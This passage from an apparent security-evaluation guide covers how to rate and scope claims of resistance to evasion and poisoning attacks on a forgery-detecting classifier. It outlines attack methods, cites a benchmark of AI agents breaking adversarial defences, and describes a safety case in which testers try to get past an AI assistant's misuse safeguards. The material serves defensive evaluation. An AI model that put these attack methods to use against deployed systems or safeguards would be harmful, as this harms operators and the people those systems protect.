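Nobody appears to have published a study of whether evaluators agree when they rate evasion or poisoning attacks with the Common Criteria table. The main evidence about agreement comes from ordinary software, where analysts score vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, whereas attack potential measures the effort an attack takes.

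Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023). The participants disagreed about common types of vulnerability, even on questions that sound factual, such as whether an attack requires the victim to act. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of that group changed their severity ratings. An evaluator may therefore disagree with their own earlier rating as well as with a colleague's.

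More experience might not solve the problem. Wunder and colleagues found that errors were related more to unclear scoring criteria than to evaluators' work experience or knowledge of the documentation. They also describe an earlier experiment with 73 participants, in which computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but the two more expert groups still gave a wide range of scores. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), which also covers 73 people, reports that security students and professionals felt confident in only about half of their assessments.

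These findings may not carry over exactly to Common Criteria ratings. CVSS users took about five minutes per assessment on average, and 30% of those surveyed had never read the documentation. Common Criteria evaluators spend far longer on an attack and have to justify each score to a certifier, but they have no agreed examples for machine learning.

Two small disagreements can change whether the screener passes. Suppose two evaluators agree that a substitute-model attack takes up to a month, which scores 4.

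| | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Result if this is the easiest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | Proficient, 3 | Standard, 0 | 7 | Fails every AVA_VAN level |
| Evaluator B | Expert, 6 | Specialised, 4 | 14 | Can meet AVA_VAN.3 |

The supplier should have two evaluators score each attack path separately before they discuss it. Comparing their scores for each factor shows disagreements that the totals might hide. If the evaluators can't resolve a disagreement by testing whether a proficient attacker with an ordinary computer succeeds, the supplier should publish both totals and base its claim on the lower one.

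Pooling experts' opinions can make ratings steadier. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) compares how 39 security experts ranked the same attacks, and reports that the rankings varied considerably between individuals but gave a more consistent answer when combined. The combined rating can still be wrong if most of the experts share the same mistaken belief about how hard an attack is.

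A trial for machine learning wouldn't be hard to organise. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) set up a study with eight raters to test whether independent experts would reproduce its severity bands for threats to AI shopping agents. Researchers could likewise give eight evaluators the attack paths on the screener and ask for attack-potential scores. They would have to allow for agreement by chance. If two evaluators each put 80% of attacks in one band and 20% in another, they would agree 68% of the time even if they assigned the bands at random (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

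Another proposal is to automate part of the rating. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026) describe the CEM as "too generic, abstract and subjective" and want to calculate attack potential from the CVSS scores of published vulnerabilities. This would save time, but any disagreement about the CVSS score would carry over into the rating. It would also be of little use for the screener, because a weakness in one operator's private classifier is unlikely to appear in a public list of vulnerabilities.

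### How long does the score last?

A rating can become too high even if the product stays the same, because researchers publish attack programs, computers become cheaper, and AI assistants help people do work that used to require an expert. The table below applies these changes one after another to the substitute-model attack on specialised hardware. The scores are illustrative.

| Change | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Potential required |
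|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rating | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 | Moderate |
| Somebody publishes a program with instructions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| The hardware becomes standard | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | Basic |
| An AI assistant lets a layman finish within a week | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Basic |

Toolkits for attacking models already exist. *Auto-ART* mentions IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which supplies ready-made attacks and defences, and OpenRT, a newer toolkit from 2026. A toolkit removes much of the programming, but the attacker may still need an expert to adapt the attack to a particular defence. An evaluator should lower the expertise score only after checking that somebody with less skill can attack the product successfully with the toolkit.

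#### AI agents that build attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested how far AI agents had got towards doing so. They gave each agent a paper describing a defence against evasion, along with the defence's code, and asked for images that defeat it. The benchmark contains 51 defences from researchers' own code and 24 that teachers of a self-study course had rewritten to make them easy to analyse.

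One agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them. Showing the agents a published attack on the same defence didn't help them much. The researchers suggest that untidy, poorly documented code makes real defences harder to attack.

These results date from March 2025, and developers have released much more capable models since, so the 21% is not good evidence that AI assistance makes little difference today. The benchmark also gives the agent the defence's code, which the forger lacks, and it doesn't cover poisoning. It is therefore more informative about what an evaluator's own AI agent could do than about what a forger's could.

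The UK AI Security Institute evaluates how well AI agents carry out conventional cyberattacks. These evaluations are relevant to the path that scored 25, in which an attacker breaks into a server and steals the screener's parameters. If an agent let a proficient attacker do the expert's work, the total would fall to 22. If it also cut the time from a month to a week, the total would fall to 19, which is Moderate. The 11 points for critical information would remain, because they depend on how closely the developer guards the information, not on how good attackers are at stealing it.

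Evaluations of this kind don't measure evasion or poisoning. An agent that can find a badly configured server hasn't shown that it can alter a licence so that a classifier accepts it, or predict how 1,000 uploads will affect next month's model. Those tasks depend on how a trained model responds to inputs and data, so they need separate tests.

#### Scoring exposure to AI attackers

Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, propose a separate score for how easily an attacker could use AI to exploit a vulnerability. They divide an attack into four steps: finding a target, preparing the malicious file, delivering it and exploiting the weakness. The analyst scores each step with yes-or-no questions:

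- 0 if a suitable AI tool or model already exists.
- 1 if no tool exists but the attacker could train one on available data.
- 2 if the attacker would first have to generate the data automatically.
- 3 if he can't do that either.

The score for vulnerability v is the lowest of the four,

GOE(v) = min(score₁, score₂, score₃, score₄).

A low score means the attacker needs little effort to use AI. Yes-or-no questions might reduce disagreement between analysts, but Mehra and colleagues have not yet validated the method with experiments.

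Taking the minimum makes the score drop too easily. A forger can use an AI assistant to research the screener's supplier, so the first step scores 0 and so does the whole vulnerability, even if AI doesn't help him alter the picture. An attacker has to complete every step, and the hardest one often determines whether he succeeds. The four separate scores would be more useful to an evaluator because he could see which parts of the CEM rating to reconsider.

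The method is also meant for AI attacks on conventional systems. It could help an evaluator check a rating for parameter theft, but the evaluator would need different steps for evasion and poisoning.

### When to rate the product again

According to Malacario and colleagues, cybersecurity certificates are typically valid for five years, but only for one version of the product in one configuration. The screener's operator retrains it every month, which would produce 60 new versions in that time, so he needs to know which events call for a new rating.

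| Trigger | What the evaluator should check | Example of the effect on a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Whether earlier attacks still work, and whether new ones work better | None if the results stay similar |
| A new interface | Upload limits, answers and permitted file types | Query attack from one account falls from 22 to 7 |
| A published attack | Whether it works on this product and who could use it | Substitute-model attack falls from 10 to 0 |
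| Leaked weights | What an attacker can now do without breaking in | Attack with the real parameters falls from 25 to 10 |

After each retraining, the operator can test the model on a fixed set of old forgeries and a batch of new ones. The old ones show whether a known attack works again, but the new model may reject those exact pictures and accept slightly different ones. If the June model accepted 10 out of 500 new forgeries and the July model accepts 30 out of 500 made the same way, chance is very unlikely to explain the rise, and the operator should ask for a new rating. The operator should also ask for one if the developer has added or changed a defence, because an attack adapted to the old defence may be useless against the new one.

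A new interface can weaken the screener even if the model doesn't change. If the operator launches a phone app that allows 50 uploads a day, a forger with one account can work as fast as a forger with ten accounts could before. If the app also displayed a confidence score, the forger would probably need fewer uploads.

When somebody publishes an attack, the evaluator should try it and adapt it if it fails. The rating falls to 0 only if a layman can use the published version in a day, as with an alteration that already works on this screener. A paper about a similar classifier might save an expert a few weeks and leave the other scores unchanged. The operator's own staff will report retraining and new interfaces, but someone has to watch for published attacks. Malacario and colleagues explain that, under the European certification scheme, a certificate holder should start a reassessment for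 each new vulnerability that applies to the product.

If the weights become public, every forger has the same access to the model as the engineer who left in May with a copy. Retraining alone won't restore the lost points, so the evaluator should test the next model with pictures prepared on the leaked one before anyone assigns it a higher rating.

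## Writing the scope statement and testing whether it is complete

A supplier whose rating has passed every check may want to advertise the product as "black-box, resists Moderate". One way to test whether that wording is complete is to look for two products that both fit it but whose claims would be refuted by different evidence. If such a pair exists, the wording leaves something out.

### One description, two claims

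Suppose companies A and B each sell a document check with this description. In both evaluations, the easiest successful attack scored 22 points on the CEM table. A's evaluator took forgeries that the check had refused and changed each colour value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. B's evaluator could try any picture of a fake licence that a person would accept as genuine.

A forger now photographs his fake licence on a patterned tablecloth and gets it accepted the same evening. A layman could do this, so the attack scores 0 points. If it fooled B's product, B's claim is false. A's claim would stand even if the attack fooled A's product, because the company can reply that a tablecloth is not a small change to a refused picture. Both companies used the label and the rating correctly, but A's customers have much less protection.

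*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* describes a gap of this kind in a real defence, a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers dropped that limit and let the attacker change the background freely, as long as the digit and the pixels next to it stayed the same. A person could still read every digit, but the classifier's robustness fell to 0%. In a simpler attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, which caused an error after a median of six queries, without any access to the model's weights, architecture or training data.

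If six uploads were enough against the document screener, a layman with one account would finish in two days and the attack would score 1 point. The figure of six doesn't apply to licences, because they differ from digits and the digit test counted any wrong digit as a success. But a supplier who tested only small pixel changes would have no evidence that the screener resists such an attack.

"Black-box" is ambiguous too. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions. Some services return only a label, while others also return the gradient, and researchers call both black-box. In one study, attackers copied a digit classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. If the screener highlighted the parts of a picture that led to a refusal, its parameters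 would still be secret, but a forger could learn much more from each upload.

### What the words leave open

The table shows how far two products could differ and still fit the description "black-box, resists Moderate".

| Open item | One product | Another product |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Acceptance of a fake licence in a chosen name | Any wrong answer |
| Permitted changes | 8 brightness steps per colour value | Any picture a person would accept |
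| Success rate and sample size | No successes in 10 trials | No successes in 3,000 trials |
| Input population | Well-lit licences from one region | Licences and passports from everywhere |
| System boundary | The classifier alone | The form, the account limit and the classifier |
| Defences in place | A clerk looks at every upload | Nobody looks |
| Attacks tried | One published program | Several attacks adapted to the product |
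| Version and expiry | A model the operator has since replaced | The current model, until the next retraining |

The input population matters even if the attacker does not alter the inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. Suppose the screener accepts one unaltered forgery in 200. If the outcomes are independent, a forger who uploads 150 different fakes in a month has a 53% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.995^150). A test can easily miss this because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, researchers often start only from inputs that the model classifies correctly.

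Some defences help a model withstand small changes to its inputs but cause more errors on ordinary inputs, which makes the test set attack easier. In one comparison of image classifiers, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A claim therefore needs to include the error rates on unaltered forgeries and on genuine documents alongside the results under attack.

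### What a success rate can show

If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. An evaluator who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper bound p after n trials without a success solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Independent trials | Successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
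|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The bound applies only to the attacks that the evaluator sampled. If all 300 trials used small pixel changes, the 1% figure does not cover a forger who draws a line across the picture. That forger might succeed every time, and more trials with small pixel changes would not reveal it.

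Pooling different attacks can also make a bound look stronger than it is. If the evaluator divides the 300 trials equally among three attacks and none succeeds, the bound for each attack is about 3%. The 1% bound holds only for a forger who chooses one of the three at random.

The trials also have to be independent. If the evaluator makes 300 pictures from ten fake licences, and the screener always gives the same result for pictures of the same licence, the evaluator has run only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%.

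Even a true 1% bound may be too weak for the buyer, because a forger has 150 uploads a month. To bound his monthly chance of at least one acceptance at 5%, the evaluator would need about 8,800 uploads without an acceptance. That is nearly the same as 59 testers making 150 uploads each, but counting each tester's 150 uploads as a single trial is safer because a forger's uploads aren't independent. A claim should therefore specify whether its rate is per upload, per forged document or per attacker.

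### Does the security target fill the gaps?

A supporter of the Common Criteria could fairly object that a rating is not meant to be read alone. The evaluator also works from the security target, where the supplier lists the threats and can describe the attacker's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. The product description must leave no doubt about which parts the evaluation covers. As an example of a mismatch, the Common Criteria describe a security target that lists very capable attackers but requires little or no vulnerability analysis. If A's security target limited the threat to small pixel changes, a buyer who read it could tell A's product from B's.

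A well-written security target settles several of the open items: the attacker's goal, the system boundary, the version, the defences and the conditions of use. The evaluation's conclusion also depends explicitly on the product's operating environment meeting the objectives set for it.

However, the Common Criteria treat the list of threats as "axiomatic", meaning they don't cover how the supplier arrived at it. An evaluator may notice an unrealistic assumption, but the general model doesn't require A to list every way of presenting a fake licence. The supplier can also shorten the list later. If somebody discovers a new vulnerability, the developer may fix the product or change the security target to exclude the vulnerability. Either change may invalidate the old results, so a buyer should compare the current security target with the previous one.

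#### When nobody has specified correct behaviour

A security target works best when the evaluator can tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. If a firewall must let only one kind of traffic through, the evaluator can check any connection against that rule. A trained model usually has no such rule, and Berghoff and colleagues warn that nobody can be entirely sure it operates correctly, even when it is not under attack.

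For many test pictures, the evaluator can recognise a wrong answer without a complete specification. If he prints a licence with an invented name, he knows it is forged because he made it. The security target can define a forgery by its origin, as a document that the issuing authority did not issue with the details shown, without having to describe what forgeries look like.

Origin is less helpful when an applicant edits a picture of his genuine licence, for instance by retyping a smudged date of birth correctly. The supplier needs an explicit rule for such edits, such as allowing brightness changes but treating any change to the text or portrait as a forgery. If two evaluators apply the rule and still disagree about a test picture, the supplier should rewrite the rule or exclude such pictures from the claim.

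Poisoning is harder to judge because a single wrong answer doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the July model, which might have made the same mistake anyway. The evaluator can train a second model on the same data without the attacker's pictures and compare the July model against it instead of against a specification.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) presents AI security as a game. A set of flags specifies what the attacker can do, such as see the trained model or add inputs during learning, and a winning condition defines success. For the screener, the flags are easy to set, and most of the work is in defining the winning condition.

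The security target includes a success rate only if the supplier decides to add one. The Common Criteria let suppliers define requirements that aren't in the catalogue, so a supplier can add a maximum acceptance rate, as biometric suppliers do for fake traits. The draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC is meant to provide objective criteria for whether a measure achieves a given goal related to a vulnerability. These criteria could help an evaluator, but somebody still has to set the goal. The security target is therefore a suitable place to specify everything the label and the rating leave open, but using the format doesn't guarantee that the supplier has done so.

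### Three fuller templates

Carlini and colleagues ask for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and for a justification of any limit on the size of changes. They allow a defence to rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it through queries. The screener's undisclosed check for edited pictures probably fails both conditions, because a new check would take time to develop and a forger can learn about the existing one from refusals. A careful supplier would assume that the forger knows how the check works.

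The template does not limit the attacker's effort. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who spends as long as necessary on the best attack. That assumption suits a research benchmark, but a buyer may be satisfied with a product if fooling it costs a forger more than a false licence is worth.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* is more useful for deciding what the attacker may submit. Besides the kinds of attacker described earlier, it includes one who may make only changes that a human can't detect. It reports finding no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to obey that restriction. It recommends motivating every set of rules with at least one real system and asking whether the attacker has an easier way to reach his goal. For example, someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop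 sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

The paper also discusses who sees the input. Viewers of a pirated boxing match tolerate odd cropping because they want the stream to stay online, whereas a guard at a door looks for anything suspicious. For the screener, the claim should specify whether a clerk sees the picture before the applicant gets an answer.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how measurements of attacker effort can support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The example is a hypothetical AI assistant whose developer wants to keep the risk from misuse below a threshold. The safety case specifies the attacker, a novice with less than $30,000, and the route to harm. Testers try to get around the safeguards, and the developer records how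 many forbidden requests each of them completes over time. A separate model then uses these results to estimate how many real attackers would persist and succeed.

Several features would also suit the screener:

- A curve of successes against time shows more than a single total, because a buyer can see whether resistance fails suddenly or gradually.
- The developer tests account closures separately and adds the resulting delay to the testers' times. An evaluator could do the same for the screener's account limit.
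- "There is no other important route to harm" is a claim of its own and needs its own evidence.
- The testers should be more competent on average than the attackers, and the developer should pay them well for finding a way through.

The safety case also includes continued testing after release and one month to respond if the estimated risk approaches the threshold. Clymer and colleagues warn that this doesn't work for harm that happens quickly. A forger could use an accepted licence the next day, so the screener's operator couldn't rely on having a month to respond. Clymer and colleagues also call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A supplier can use their method of measuring effort without adopting their estimate of harm.

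| | Carlini and colleagues | *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* | Clymer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Stated and justified | Chosen from five levels to match a real attacker | Any request to the assistant |
| Effort | No limit | Limits on queries where they are realistic | Measured in testers' time |
| Success | Success rate for each permitted size of change | Errors on the inputs a real attacker would submit | Expected harm compared with a threshold |
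| Change over time | No expiry date | Asks whether attacker and defender take repeated turns | Continued testing and a deadline for responding |

### Two finished scope statements

The statements below combine the useful parts of these templates with the attack-potential rating. All the results are invented. A forger might attack the current model or try to influence the next one, so the supplier needs a separate statement for each case.

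| Field | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Component and version | The June version, identified by checksums of the model and the surrounding code | The June edition of the retraining procedure, which produces the July version |
| System boundary | Includes the form, upload limit, classifier and check for edited pictures; excludes theft from the server | Includes the choice of submissions, their labels and the training; excludes dishonest staff, the public starting model and software libraries |
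| Correct behaviour | Refuse any licence that the authority did not issue with the details shown, and any picture too poor to read | Refuse every marked fake that a twin model, trained without the attacker's pictures, refuses |
| Attacker and goal | An outside forger wants one "accept" for a driving licence with a false name and portrait | An outside forger wants the July version to accept a fake driving licence that carries a mark he has chosen |
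| Knowledge | Knows the public starting model and how the check works; lacks the parameters, code and submissions | Knows the starting model and the retraining date; lacks other people's submissions and the training settings |
| Access | One account, 150 uploads over 30 days, one-word answers | One account, 150 uploads before the retraining and 150 after it; no choice of labels |
| Share of training data | Not applicable | 0.15% of all pictures, and up to 5% of the 3,000 from the smallest region |
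| Permitted changes | Any picture that shows the false name and portrait legibly | Any picture before the retraining; afterwards, as for evasion but with the mark |
| Input population | Driving licences from all regions, in proportion to last year's applications; no passports | The same |
| Defences in place | The upload limit and the check; no clerk sees the picture before the answer | A clerk labels every submission; in spot checks, clerks took 2% of fakes for genuine |
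| Operating conditions | One account per person, enforced by a code sent by post; the evaluator tried for a week to open a second account and failed | The same |
| Effort covered | Attacks of up to 9 points on the CEM:2022 table | Attacks of up to 13 points on the same table |
| Attacks tried | Lines, blurring and new backgrounds by hand (4 points); a query attack adapted to the check (7); a published substitute-model program with instructions (7) | Small printed marks (13); faint patterns across the whole picture (13); three of the 150 pictures wrongly labelled genuine, to match the clerks' error rate |
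| Success measure | At least one acceptance in 150 uploads; the claim is false if more than 5% of campaigns with any listed attack succeed | At least one of 150 marked fakes passes the July version but not the twin; the claim is false if more than 14% of retrainings under any listed attack allow this |
| Results | No successes in 59 campaigns for each attack, each with a different fake licence | No successes in 20 retrainings for each attack, each with a different mark |
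| Known successful attacks | An expert's own substitute model: 17 of 59 campaigns (10 points) | Ten accounts with 1,000 pictures, outside the operating conditions: 6 of 20 retrainings |
| Errors without an attack | Refused 60 of 2,000 genuine licences; accepted none of 3,000 unaltered fakes | The twins refused between 55 and 70 of the same genuine licences |
| Expiry | When the operator replaces the June version, or earlier if an event calls for a new rating | When anyone changes the selection, labelling, training code or starting model, or if an event calls for a new rating |

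The screener as a whole resists only Basic attackers, because an expert using a substitute model can get past it with an attack rated at 10 points. A buyer who saw only the poisoning statement, which covers attacks rated up to 13 points, would overestimate the product's resistance. Attacks by the former engineer need a separate statement.

The poisoning claim has the weaker bound because each retraining counts as one trial. Showing 150 marked fakes to a single poisoned model reveals a lot about that model but little about how often poisoning works. To lower the bound from 14% to 5%, the supplier would have to retrain the screener 59 times for each attack. The comparison with the twin somewhat disadvantages the supplier, because two models can also disagree by chance.

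Each bound has 95% confidence on its own. The chance that all three evasion bounds hold together could be as low as 85%, so a supplier who wants 95% confidence in the whole statement needs more campaigns for each attack.

#### Trying to break the evasion statement

The test that separated A from B also works on the finished statement. The smallest region supplies 3% of applications, so about two of the 59 campaigns for each attack use its licences. Suppose 30% of campaigns with that region's licences would succeed and no others would. There would be a 49% chance that both of the region's campaigns fail and the evaluator misses the weakness. The overall success rate would be 0.9%, within the promised 5%, but a forger who chose that region would succeed 30% of the time.

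A second product could have a success rate of 0.9% in every region and still fit the same statement. The supplier can distinguish the two by promising a maximum rate for each region and running 59 campaigns per attack in each region, or by excluding regions with too few tests.

The statement also omits who carried out the campaigns. Novices and experienced testers could each report no successes in 59 campaigns, but the experienced testers' result would be much better evidence. The supplier should add the testers' experience, the time they had and how they were paid. Someone can always think of another difference between two products, so a supplier can reasonably stop adding details when the remaining differences wouldn't change a buyer's decision.

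### A reviewer's checklist

Carlini and colleagues warn that meeting their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and that some of the strongest defences don't meet every item. The checklist here has the same limits. A reviewer should first try to construct two products that fit the scope statement but differ in a way that matters, and then use the checklist.

| Common defect | Question for the supplier |
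|---|---|
| A band without its table or meaning | Which table and edition did the evaluator use, and is "Moderate" the potential required or the potential resisted? |
| An unexplained limit on changes | Which real attacker would keep to this limit? |
| An easier route just outside the claim | What would the attacker do if the tested attacks were impossible? |
| No rule for correct behaviour | Could two evaluators disagree about whether a test picture was a forgery? |
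| A rate without a unit | Is the rate per upload, per fake licence, per attacker or per retraining? |
| Dependent trials | How many different fake licences, marks and testers did the evaluation use? |
| One bound for several attacks or groups | How many trials did each attack and each region get? |
| Missing failures | Did the evaluator leave out forgeries that the screener accepted before anyone altered them? |
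| No figures for normal use | How many genuine licences does the screener refuse? |
| An untested assumption | Who tried to open a second account, and what is the rating if someone manages it? |
| A secret that the supplier can't replace | How soon could the supplier change the check for edited pictures if a forger worked it out? |
| Only failed attacks in the report | What is the easiest attack that worked? |
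| A threat that has disappeared | Did the previous statement cover an attack that this one excludes? |
| No expiry | Which event ends the claim, and who watches for it? |
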